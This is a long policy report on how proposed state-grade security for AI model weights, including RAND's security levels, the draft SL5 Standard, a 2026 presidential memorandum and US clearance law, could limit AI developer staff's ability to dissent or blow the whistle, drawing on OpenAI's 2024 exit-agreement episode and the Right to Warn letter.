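# How state-grade weight security and government AI projects could constrain employee dissent

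## How staff at AI developers challenge unsafe decisions today

Companies that train the most advanced AI models hold files and know-how that foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal. State-grade security is security that can withstand priority operations by the most capable states. It would probably involve the security clearances, compartments, polygraphs and classification that governments already use to guard military secrets. A government AI project, meaning AI development that a state directs, owns or contracts for under national security rules, would involve the same controls.

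Security controls meant to stop thieves also affect staff at AI developers, who are often the first to see an unsafe decision. Rules that limit what staff know and whom they may talk to also limit how they can object. Dissent means any challenge by staff to a decision, from a complaint in a meeting to a resignation. Whistleblowing is dissent that reports suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who can act on it. Most worries about AI and state secrecy still concern forecasts and proposals, so what staff can do now is the baseline for judging any later loss.

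### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which take enormous computing power, data and skill to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both since overtaken by newer models. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the computers to run them and a description of the model's architecture, which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights themselves. The developer's usage limits and monitoring run on its own servers, so they would not apply to the stolen copy. A state could therefore obtain a rival's best model, including any capabilities for cyberattack or weapons research, through one successful intelligence operation.

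Model weights are terabytes of data that someone has to move past a guard or a network monitor. Algorithmic secrets, the methods for training a leading model, are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. Protecting weights mostly means restricting machines, but protecting algorithmic secrets means restricting conversation, which is how staff raise objections.

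Both kinds of theft are easier with help from inside. An insider threat is a person with legitimate access who might steal, leak or sabotage out of grievance, for money or under pressure. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting a candidate chosen by the attacker hired. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a great deal, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

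RAND defined security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and RAND explicitly counts disgruntled employees as insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state-backed hacking groups. SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and it is the closest thing to a formal definition of state-grade security.

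The RAND researchers judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. A private task force has since begun writing a standard for it. The burdens on staff begin below SL5. The SL4 list includes "prioritizing leak prevention over other organizational goals", and read literally, those other goals would include safety.

### Why staff see danger first

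RAND names five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation's site. Outsiders normally have access to the model only in the last two. By then staff have monitored its training, tested it and often used it within the company.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once someone bypasses its safeguards. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think anyone could evade, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public. Nobody outside the company would have reason to doubt the public account, and it is far from certain that the company has broken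 any law.

Better official oversight would reduce this dependence on insiders but not end it. Bullock and Arnold point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices a heavily regulated and fairly well understood industry but has still found tips valuable enough to pay whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since its programme began in 2012.

### Six routes

An employee who thinks a decision is unsafe has roughly six ways to challenge it. Each requires some mix of knowledge of the problem, contact with others who share the concern, access to someone who can act on it, legal protection, and an income that continues afterward.

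1. Objecting internally. The objector needs to know about the decision in time, to reach someone with authority over it, and to trust that the argument will not end a career. In May 2024 OpenAI's executives answered staff questions about the company's contract for leavers at a company meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

2. Refusing or stopping work. This takes knowledge of what one's own task contributes to, and enough money to live on if the company responds with dismissal. A manager can reassign one person's work, so numbers help. The best-known AI example was no protest against an unsafe project. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) recounts.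 He was back within five days.

3. Organising with colleagues. People first have to find out that others share their worry. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, argue that the aircraft maker Boeing could dismiss complaints one at a time because the employees who had each seen a hazard did not know of one another. In AI, twelve former OpenAI employees jointly asked a federal judge in April 2025 for permission to argue that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots, Fortune (2025) reported.

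4. Reporting to a regulator or legislator. The employee must know whom to tell, have a legal right to tell them, and find an official who understands the subject. One AI worker whom Wilson and colleagues quote from an anonymous survey had known of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, did testify before the US Senate, in September 2024.

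5. Resigning and speaking. This requires savings or another job, and freedom from contract terms that outlast employment. The speaker's knowledge also starts to go stale on the day of departure. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI this way in April 2024.

6. Going to the press. A source needs a reporter, usually some documents, and either anonymity or a willingness to face a lawsuit. In May 2024 former employees of OpenAI gave the news site Vox their accounts of its exit paperwork, and Vox also obtained leaked documents.

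Several of these examples belong to one episode, and it shows how much the routes depend on each other.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mainly on forecasting. When he announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum, he explained that he thought speed was taking priority over safety. He did not mention that he had refused to sign an exit agreement. He disclosed this on 11 May, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers. In a comment on the forum, he wrote that refusing had cost him equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets later put the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

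Six days after the comment, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) posted the key passage the same day.

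An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects a company's secrets, but a non-disparagement clause like this one covers opinions too, including, as Bullock and Arnold note, criticism based entirely on public facts. Departing employees who signed also could not mention the clause itself, so current employees had little chance to learn of it and object.

Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known the exit documents contained a provision for doing so. Leaked company papers used in Vox's second article soon cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, bore Altman's signature, and Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that he did know.

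Piper's follow-up also described how the company obtained signatures. In two cases the termination documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One former employee who took legal advice and declined to sign then faced a different threat, that the company could stop him from selling his equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* (2024) includes extracts from both articles.

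On 23 May OpenAI gave way and told former staff in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released past employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

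The reversal came twelve days after Kokotajlo's comment. It required his willingness to give up most of his family's wealth, a reporter, leaked documents, and then questions from staff once they had something to ask about. The company kept its confidentiality agreements, and Kokotajlo remained bound by the one he had signed when he joined.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, one current and one former, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey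 Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose these dangers themselves, they said, if confidentiality agreements didn't prevent it. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it concentrates on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

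They asked companies to commit to four principles. First, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with a critic's vested economic benefits. Second, it would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories added that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public with confidential information.

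An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. In July, whistleblowers from the company complained to the SEC that its agreements violated federal whistleblower rules. AIWI found no public sign of what the SEC did with the complaint.

### What has changed since

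The most visible change is in contracts. Anthropic, a rival developer, had similar wording in its standard severance agreements, but began removing it in June 2024 and promised not to enforce the old versions. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognises a right to report to government agencies. AIWI's reviewers doubt that the promise is legally binding, and they could not tell how independent investigations are of the company's lawyers and executives.

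Protection for staff is less consistent elsewhere. AIWI cites a January 2026 index that scored companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to blow the whistle on safety. Anthropic scored ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google each scored seven, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers each scored zero. California enacted some protection for AI whistleblowers in 2025, but a federal bill was still before Congress in mid-2026.

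In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, named after a platform where developers share AI models (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an open letter in which they denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that their safety concerns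 had played no part in the decision.

Whoever is right, the dispute concerns a kind of disclosure that the list of routes classifies poorly. Wilson and colleagues sort listeners into the employer, the government and everyone else, so a disclosure to a safety organisation counts as public, just like one to a newspaper. Yet the Right to Warn signatories had asked companies to accept an outside expert body as one of the listeners. A safety researcher may regard talking to such a body as an extension of the job, while a security team may consider it a leak.

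### Mistaken and dishonest dissent

Employers can have good reason to distrust dissenters. An employee may know about a worrying test result but not that another team has already fixed the problem. Platformer was broadly sympathetic to the 2024 signatories but found their charges thin, and complained that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. It acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of substance. Outsiders cannot easily tell a poorly supported concern from one whose evidence is confidential, and tighter secrecy would make this harder. Employees also do not always favour caution. The staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023 owned equity that his commercial plans stood to make very valuable.

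Bullock and Arnold want stronger protection for whistleblowers, but they concede that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a competitor without being punished. Wilson and colleagues think this fear may be overblown. They know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets, and they point out that someone can often report that a model is dangerous without explaining how the company built it.

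That answer is fair for most industries, but it is weaker where a foreign intelligence service may be recruiting, because a spy caught with copied files or a saboteur who has halted a training run has good reason to claim they acted on conscience. RAND's recommendations for SL3 include automated systems that look for unusual behaviour around the weights. Such a system will flag the same suspicious download whether the employee is gathering evidence for a regulator or working for another government.

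## What has been proposed and what governments have done

Most of the personnel controls in this debate have been proposed but not implemented. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed the starkest list. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI would soon decide the balance of military power and that American companies were guarding it like ordinary business software.

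### Aschenbrenner's locked-down project

Aschenbrenner expected China, once it grasped the stakes, to spend billions of dollars and assign thousands of people to infiltrating American AI companies. He thought developers would need "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances" and regular integrity tests for employees to keep them out. Staff would face "constant monitoring and substantially reduced freedoms to leave", and information would be rigidly siloed. All researchers would work in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a secure room of the kind governments use to handle intelligence, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran.

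He raised the threat of prison separately, when explaining why companies cannot manage this alone. He wrote that only a government has the authority to vet employees so intensely and to "threaten imprisonment for leaking secrets".

He did not define "freedoms to leave", which could mean leaving the building, the country or the job. He worried that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone who knew the secrets, so he probably at least partly meant resignation. Limits on resignation would make it harder for employees to leave as Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024.

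Aschenbrenner defended all this partly on safety grounds. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just before that model began improving itself quickly. China could then start the same process, and both countries would race through it without precautions. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. Many people who worry about reckless AI development want very tight security for this reason.

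He was just as worried about algorithmic secrets, and estimated that stealing them would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets in 2024, with almost no background checks, though perhaps only dozens at any company needed the details of a given breakthrough. He proposed to vet, silo and closely monitor this smaller group, who would also be the people best placed to notice if the breakthrough was dangerous.

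He accepted that security might slow a company's research by 10 per cent and put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. But he argued that the country would still do better with research at 90 per cent of full speed than with faster research that China could promptly steal.

His case for a government project started from the same threat. A security expert told him that even after a crash effort by private industry, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that getting the odds down to single digits would take something close to a government project. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have such a project by 2027 or 2028 and gave two more reasons for it. He did not want a chief executive commanding what he considered a weapon, and he doubted that companies under commercial pressure would slow down when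 they should.

The project might not involve nationalisation. Aschenbrenner imagined a relationship like the Pentagon's with the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies. Developers might "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called it the only sane option.

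In one of Aschenbrenner's examples, tests of whether a model is under control give ambiguous results, intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, and the project must decide whether to delay its next training run by three months. The researchers who ran the tests might strongly favor a delay, but they would be working under surveillance and could go to prison for telling an outsider. Aschenbrenner trusted the state's established checks, including courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. Those checks are weaker against an order that is legal but reckless, as an order to continue the training run could easily be.

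Aschenbrenner had himself dissented over security at OpenAI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the company had reprimanded him for sharing a memo about its poor security with board members, and had later fired him for an alleged leak. By his account, the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him because of his security concerns.

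### RAND's levels and Nevo's sprint

RAND's advice in 2024 was much milder. RAND urged developers to take several steps right away, including cutting the number of people with access to the weights and setting up insider-threat programmes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for protecting algorithmic secrets. Each is meant to stop the same class of attacker as the corresponding security level for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and higher levels intrude more on employees' lives.

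ISL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. It includes screening of new hires, spot checks and software that monitors for unusual behaviour. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter. RAND's researchers thought these measures would be noticeable but familiar to a defence contractor.

At ISL4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading intelligence services, the employer starts to regulate employees' private lives. Staff must report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The company reviews their publications, has policies for their social media use, and screens them as they leave secure areas. Staff must also take holidays, because irregularities may surface while they are away. The company may also plant false information to trace leaks. An employee who gave this material to a journalist in good faith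 could both reveal themselves as the source and discredit the story.

At ISL5, some secrets are restricted to people with a clearance or an equivalent check. Nobody may work on these secrets remotely or belong to two of the top compartments. The listed measures also include on-site living quarters. The researchers expected companies at ISL4 or ISL5 to need government help, as with SL5 for weights.

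This scheme introduces whistleblower reporting and protection at ISL2, well below the intrusive measures. Because the levels are cumulative, both should also apply at every higher level. But RAND lists them under insider threats, alongside exit procedures and security training. Reporting a chief executive who ignores a test result requires a different channel from reporting a colleague who copies files. Even a good ISL2 hotline would need to be redesigned for ISL4, where staff cannot bring in their own devices.

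The choice of experts may explain some of this. Twenty people took part in RAND's workshop and written exercises. Security engineers and security managers were the largest groups, while one participant listed expertise in AI safety and one in AI research. The experts argued sharply over measures that would damage productivity and company culture. RAND does not recommend that any company adopt ISL5. It describes what stopping a given attacker would probably require and leaves the company to decide whether the secret justifies those measures.

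In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposed a two-to-three-year government programme to develop the tools for SL5, so that the country could use them if it ever needed to. He argued that companies would not do this unprompted because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, and because whichever company spends heavily on security first falls behind the others.

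Under Nevo's plan, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would design screening for AI staff with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for federal clearances. He acknowledged that the screening might require exceptions to employment law and pointed to the nuclear power industry as a precedent. The government would speed up clearances for key people in industry so it could share threat intelligence with them. It would also test companies' defences every quarter with real intelligence techniques, including social engineering and using insiders' credentials.

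Nevo also wanted clear procedures for staff to contact government agencies when they noticed suspicious activity or received threats. He had espionage in mind, but people worried about their employer's conduct could use similar procedures.

### The SL5 Standard and its private clearances

The most detailed plan for staff comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the plan, version 0.1. It adds to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It is designed for a company close to automating its own AI research, and for attacks comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to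 $1 billion.

The draft sorts every job into one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. At every level the employee fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that applicants for a US government clearance complete. The company repeats its screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The obligations grow with the level:

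- SenL-1 and SenL-2: a standard confidentiality agreement and an acknowledgement of monitoring.
- SenL-3: reporting of foreign contacts, and restrictions on second jobs.
- SenL-4: notification of travel, acceptance that critical operations need two people, and interviews with the employee and with references.
- SenL-5: special rules for custodians, and restrictions that continue after employment.

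Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas, the Red Zones, without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. Everyone else, including staff at SenL-4, must have an escort and has their activity there logged. Phones, cameras and microphones stay outside. An employee who sees something alarming in a Red Zone will therefore have a witness, who could help or be an obstacle, but no recording.

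Thiergart and colleagues call the SenL system the strongest practical private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is strong enough. Companies that want high-level vetting can either run the SenL tiers themselves or seek a formal partnership in which the government contributes its investigative powers. The draft mentions classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new laws as ways to form such a partnership, and lists the choice between the two options as an open question.

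According to a RAND study of federal vetting, a company's employees can get security clearances only if a government agency sponsors them and they need classified information for official duties. An AI developer working only on its own models might not have that need, so a classified contract could matter a great deal.

The choice also affects who judges the employee. On the private path, the company's chief security officer does work that government officials do in the public system, so the company controls the access of employees who may want to challenge its decisions. Under a government partnership, people outside the company would make at least part of the judgement. They might not be more tolerant of dissent, particularly if the government wants the project to go faster.

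Version 0.1 contains nothing on polygraphs, appeals, dissent or whistleblowing. It leaves the detailed rules for judging applicants, the thresholds for monitoring and the "operational safeguards" to a separate SenL framework document, which may include an appeal procedure. But a company could adopt everything in the main draft without giving staff any way to contest the loss of an access level or report an unsafe order.

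The insider-threat measures in the SL5 draft could catch dissenters by accident. The government catalogue it builds on describes behaviour that often precedes insider crime, including "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers". The catalogue suggests using personnel records to direct closer monitoring, though it also warns about privacy and advises involving lawyers. The SL5 draft adds that a company should take protective action, including suspending access, when risk indicators emerge. An employee who has spent months arguing that a model is unsafe may well look disgruntled and have fallen out with colleagues. Under the draft, security staff, lawyers and human resources run the insider-threat programme together, with no role for a safety team that might recognise the employee's argument.

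The Task Force's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though being listed does not imply endorsement. The Standard is still a voluntary draft, but MATS, a research training programme where Lisa Thiergart is a mentor, reports that her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers.

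### From voluntary testing to a national project

Governments can become involved without changing personnel rules, and the loosest such arrangement is voluntary testing. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then, a related taskforce on national security testing had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

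R&D World (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June 2026 supports voluntary review of models with strong cyber capabilities, and that the administration measures those capabilities with a classified benchmark. Presumably, some people who build a model will therefore not be allowed to know exactly which test it passed or failed.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, better protection for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

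Section 4(c) allows companies to decline to take part and allows partnerships to leave out vetting. It does not make a clearance a condition of working on AI. But the presidential directive is in force, and it makes the government path to vetting, which the SL5 paper had left as an open question, available to any company that wants it.

In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), lawyers propose that the government keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send the company only a recommendation on whether to grant access. That would ease a conflict with California law, which lets employees request copies of certain background reports that outside investigators write about them. It would also give an employee who lost access less information with which to contest the decision. The article recommends matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do,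 so that most staff would face only basic checks.

Other parts of NSPM-11 affect dissent by whole companies. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or prevent the use of AI systems on which military and intelligence personnel depend. Companies also may not materially modify these systems without the government's knowledge and approval. With some exceptions, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Even if staff persuaded management that a deployed model was dangerous, management might therefore be unable to withdraw it.

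The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, but it creates no channel for company staff to report violations. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the public text may not contain all the rules.

Government-owned facilities would involve the state more directly. Nevo proposed that the Pentagon or the Department of Energy lead construction of SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them like the national laboratories. Only vetted people who needed access for their work could enter. The Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, already brings companies together with those laboratories. NSPM-11 directs the energy secretary to work with private partners to use the mission for national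 security too.

The most far-reaching proposals are for a single national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The commission specified long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a high priority in defence procurement, but no personnel rules. In 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI examined what a national superintelligence project would require, focusing on protection against espionage and sabotage.

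Staff could face the personnel rules of a wartime project long before they work for one employer at one fenced site. A publicly traded company that signs a classified contract and accepts government vetting may already have most of the controls Aschenbrenner lists. In late 2026 the leading American developers were still separate companies in fierce competition, so an engineer who disliked the rules at one could apply to another, an option that a merged project would remove.

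### Pressure for tighter controls

Supporters of tighter security can point to a case from early 2024, when American prosecutors announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. Aschenbrenner thought such cases were a small fraction of the thefts taking place. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading everything from the American labs every night. Outsiders cannot easily test that assumption.

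Companies have also brought in people with intelligence backgrounds. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, to its board in June 2024. Unlike most technology executives, such people know how foreign intelligence services operate. They also come from institutions that treat most unauthorised disclosure as a crime, and they may bring that attitude with them. Experts at RAND's workshop were similarly divided by background over physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential.

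Some of the pressure concerns nationality. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. Administration officials reportedly suggested barring foreign employees at American companies from the most advanced models, then left the ban out of the June 2026 order after the industry objected. Later that month, an export-control letter to Anthropic had much the same effect on its foreign staff as the ban would have had, until the Commerce Department withdrew the restriction.

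### Where each control stands

Companies rarely publish their internal security rules, so individual developers may already use some of the measures that public evidence shows only as proposals.

| Control | Status at AI developers, late 2026 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements | In force | Standard at leading developers, several of which have dropped or narrowed bans on criticism |
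| Sharing research only with teams that need it | Partly adopted | Probably common in an informal version; formal compartments are less certain |
| Government help with vetting | Partly adopted | Available under a June 2026 directive to companies that want it |
| Prison for leaking secrets | Partly adopted | Prosecutors already charge theft of trade secrets; Aschenbrenner's threat would cover leaks more broadly |
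| Private sensitivity tiers with repeated screening | Only proposed | First draft published in 2026 |
| Government clearances for all core researchers | Only proposed | Would need agency sponsorship or a new legal basis |
| Regular integrity tests and constant monitoring | Only proposed | Ordinary workplace monitoring is much lighter |
| Reporting of relationships, foreign contacts and travel | Only proposed | Begins at SenL-3 or ISL4 |
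| Employer review of publications and social media | Only proposed | Begins at ISL4 |
| Research confined to secure sites, with living quarters | Only proposed | ISL5 |
| Reduced freedom to leave, or restrictions after leaving | Only proposed | Aschenbrenner's list and SenL-5 |
| Ban on foreign staff using frontier models | Only proposed | Officials dropped the general idea; one company faced a temporary equivalent |
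| Single national project | Only proposed | Recommended to Congress in 2024 |

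## Clearances and vetting: when keeping a job depends on keeping access

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with classified information, and the government can reverse it. If a developer's core research became classified, a researcher without a clearance could not read the code, join the meetings or enter the building. Losing the clearance would end the job even if nobody at the company wanted the researcher to leave. Most staff at AI developers do not need a clearance today, but the American system that would apply to them is decades old and well documented.

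### From questionnaire to appeal

After an agency agrees to sponsor an applicant, the applicant fills in the SF-86, a questionnaire that covers past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, among other things. Investigators check the answers against official records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. If the applicant raised objections at work, a former manager may describe them to investigators as principled or as someone who ignored instructions.

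LawAI, a legal research institute, estimates in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. These waits may shrink because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency says it wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

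Officials called adjudicators then decide the case under *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD-4), a standard written by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Its 13 guidelines, listed by the law firm Compass Rose Legal Group, include allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and the handling of protected information. Adjudicators are supposed to weigh the "whole person", which according to DCSA's *DOD CAF Whole Person Factsheet* (2021) includes the person's motives, maturity at the time of the conduct and later changes in behaviour. If they still have doubts, SEAD-4 requires them to decide in favour of national security, which means against the applicant.

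Several guidelines could count against someone who acts on a disagreement with policy, although none makes the disagreement itself a ground for refusing a clearance. Guideline E, on personal conduct, covers unwillingness to comply with rules, which might apply to an engineer who refuses to start a training run. Guideline K covers disclosing protected information to unauthorised people, including journalists. Under Guideline L, paid or volunteer work for any organisation that analyses or publishes material on defence or "protected technology" is a possible concern. Those organisations could include AI safety groups, although an adjudicator may accept the work if the employee reported it and it creates no conflict.

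Vetting continues after approval. Automated systems check cleared people against criminal, financial and other records, and they must report foreign travel, foreign contacts and approaches from journalists seeking classified information. A companion directive, SEAD-3, also requires them to report colleagues who seem unwilling to follow rules or cooperate with security. An employee who sought allies before refusing an order would be confiding in people required to report the refusal.

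An agency can suspend an employee's access before it investigates a concern. Marcus Allen, an FBI analyst, had sent colleagues material that questioned the bureau's account of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The FBI suspended his clearance in early 2022 and stopped his pay. In 2024 it restored the clearance and agreed to 27 months of back pay. Someone with a mortgage may not be able to go that long without pay, and an AI researcher's knowledge would be badly out of date by then.

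If the agency decides to revoke the clearance, the employee receives a statement of reasons and can reply to it. In one Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals case, a Pentagon employee replied in July 2022 and lost her clearance in October. That December, a memorandum gave her and others in her position the right to a hearing, which employees of defence contractors already had. Contractors' employees can call and cross-examine witnesses before an administrative judge, then go to an appeal board. AI developers' staff would presumably get the same hearing under a defence contract, though not necessarily under a contract with an intelligence agency.

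Anyone whose clearance is revoked must also report it when applying for another, because the SF-86 asks about earlier denials, suspensions and revocations. Today an AI researcher who lost a clearance could still find well-paid work that does not need one. If every leading developer put its core research under the same government's clearance rules, a single revocation could shut the researcher out of all of them.

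### What the Supreme Court left to outsiders

The leading case on outside review of clearances concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine refit base in Washington state where every job required a clearance. It did not involve whistleblowing. The Navy refused Egan a clearance, citing criminal convictions, his failure to disclose two of them and a past drinking problem, and then removed him from his job. Federal employees can usually challenge a removal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that examines the employer's reasons. Egan wanted the board to examine why the Navy had refused the clearance.

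In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board had no such power. The board could check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had denied one and followed the required procedure, but it could not decide whether Egan was a security risk. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". He considered the decision a prediction about future behaviour, which an outside body was poorly placed to second-guess. The dissenters believed Congress had meant employees in Egan's position to have an independent hearing on whether they were security risks.

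*Egan* gives a government agency a strong incentive to deal with a troublesome employee by revoking their clearance. An agency that dismisses an objector for misconduct may have to prove the misconduct to an outside reviewer. If it instead revokes the objector's clearance and then dismisses them for not having one, the reviewer can check little except the procedure.

The ruling has limits. It concerned an administrative board's powers under a statute and did not involve a constitutional claim. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that an employee could sue over colleagues' knowingly false reports to security officials, but not over the officials' own judgement. That would matter to a researcher whose manager invented a security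 complaint, but false reports are hard to prove, and the plaintiff eventually lost.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and after the war he advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, for technical and moral reasons. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. In December 1953, after a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, the AEC suspended his clearance.

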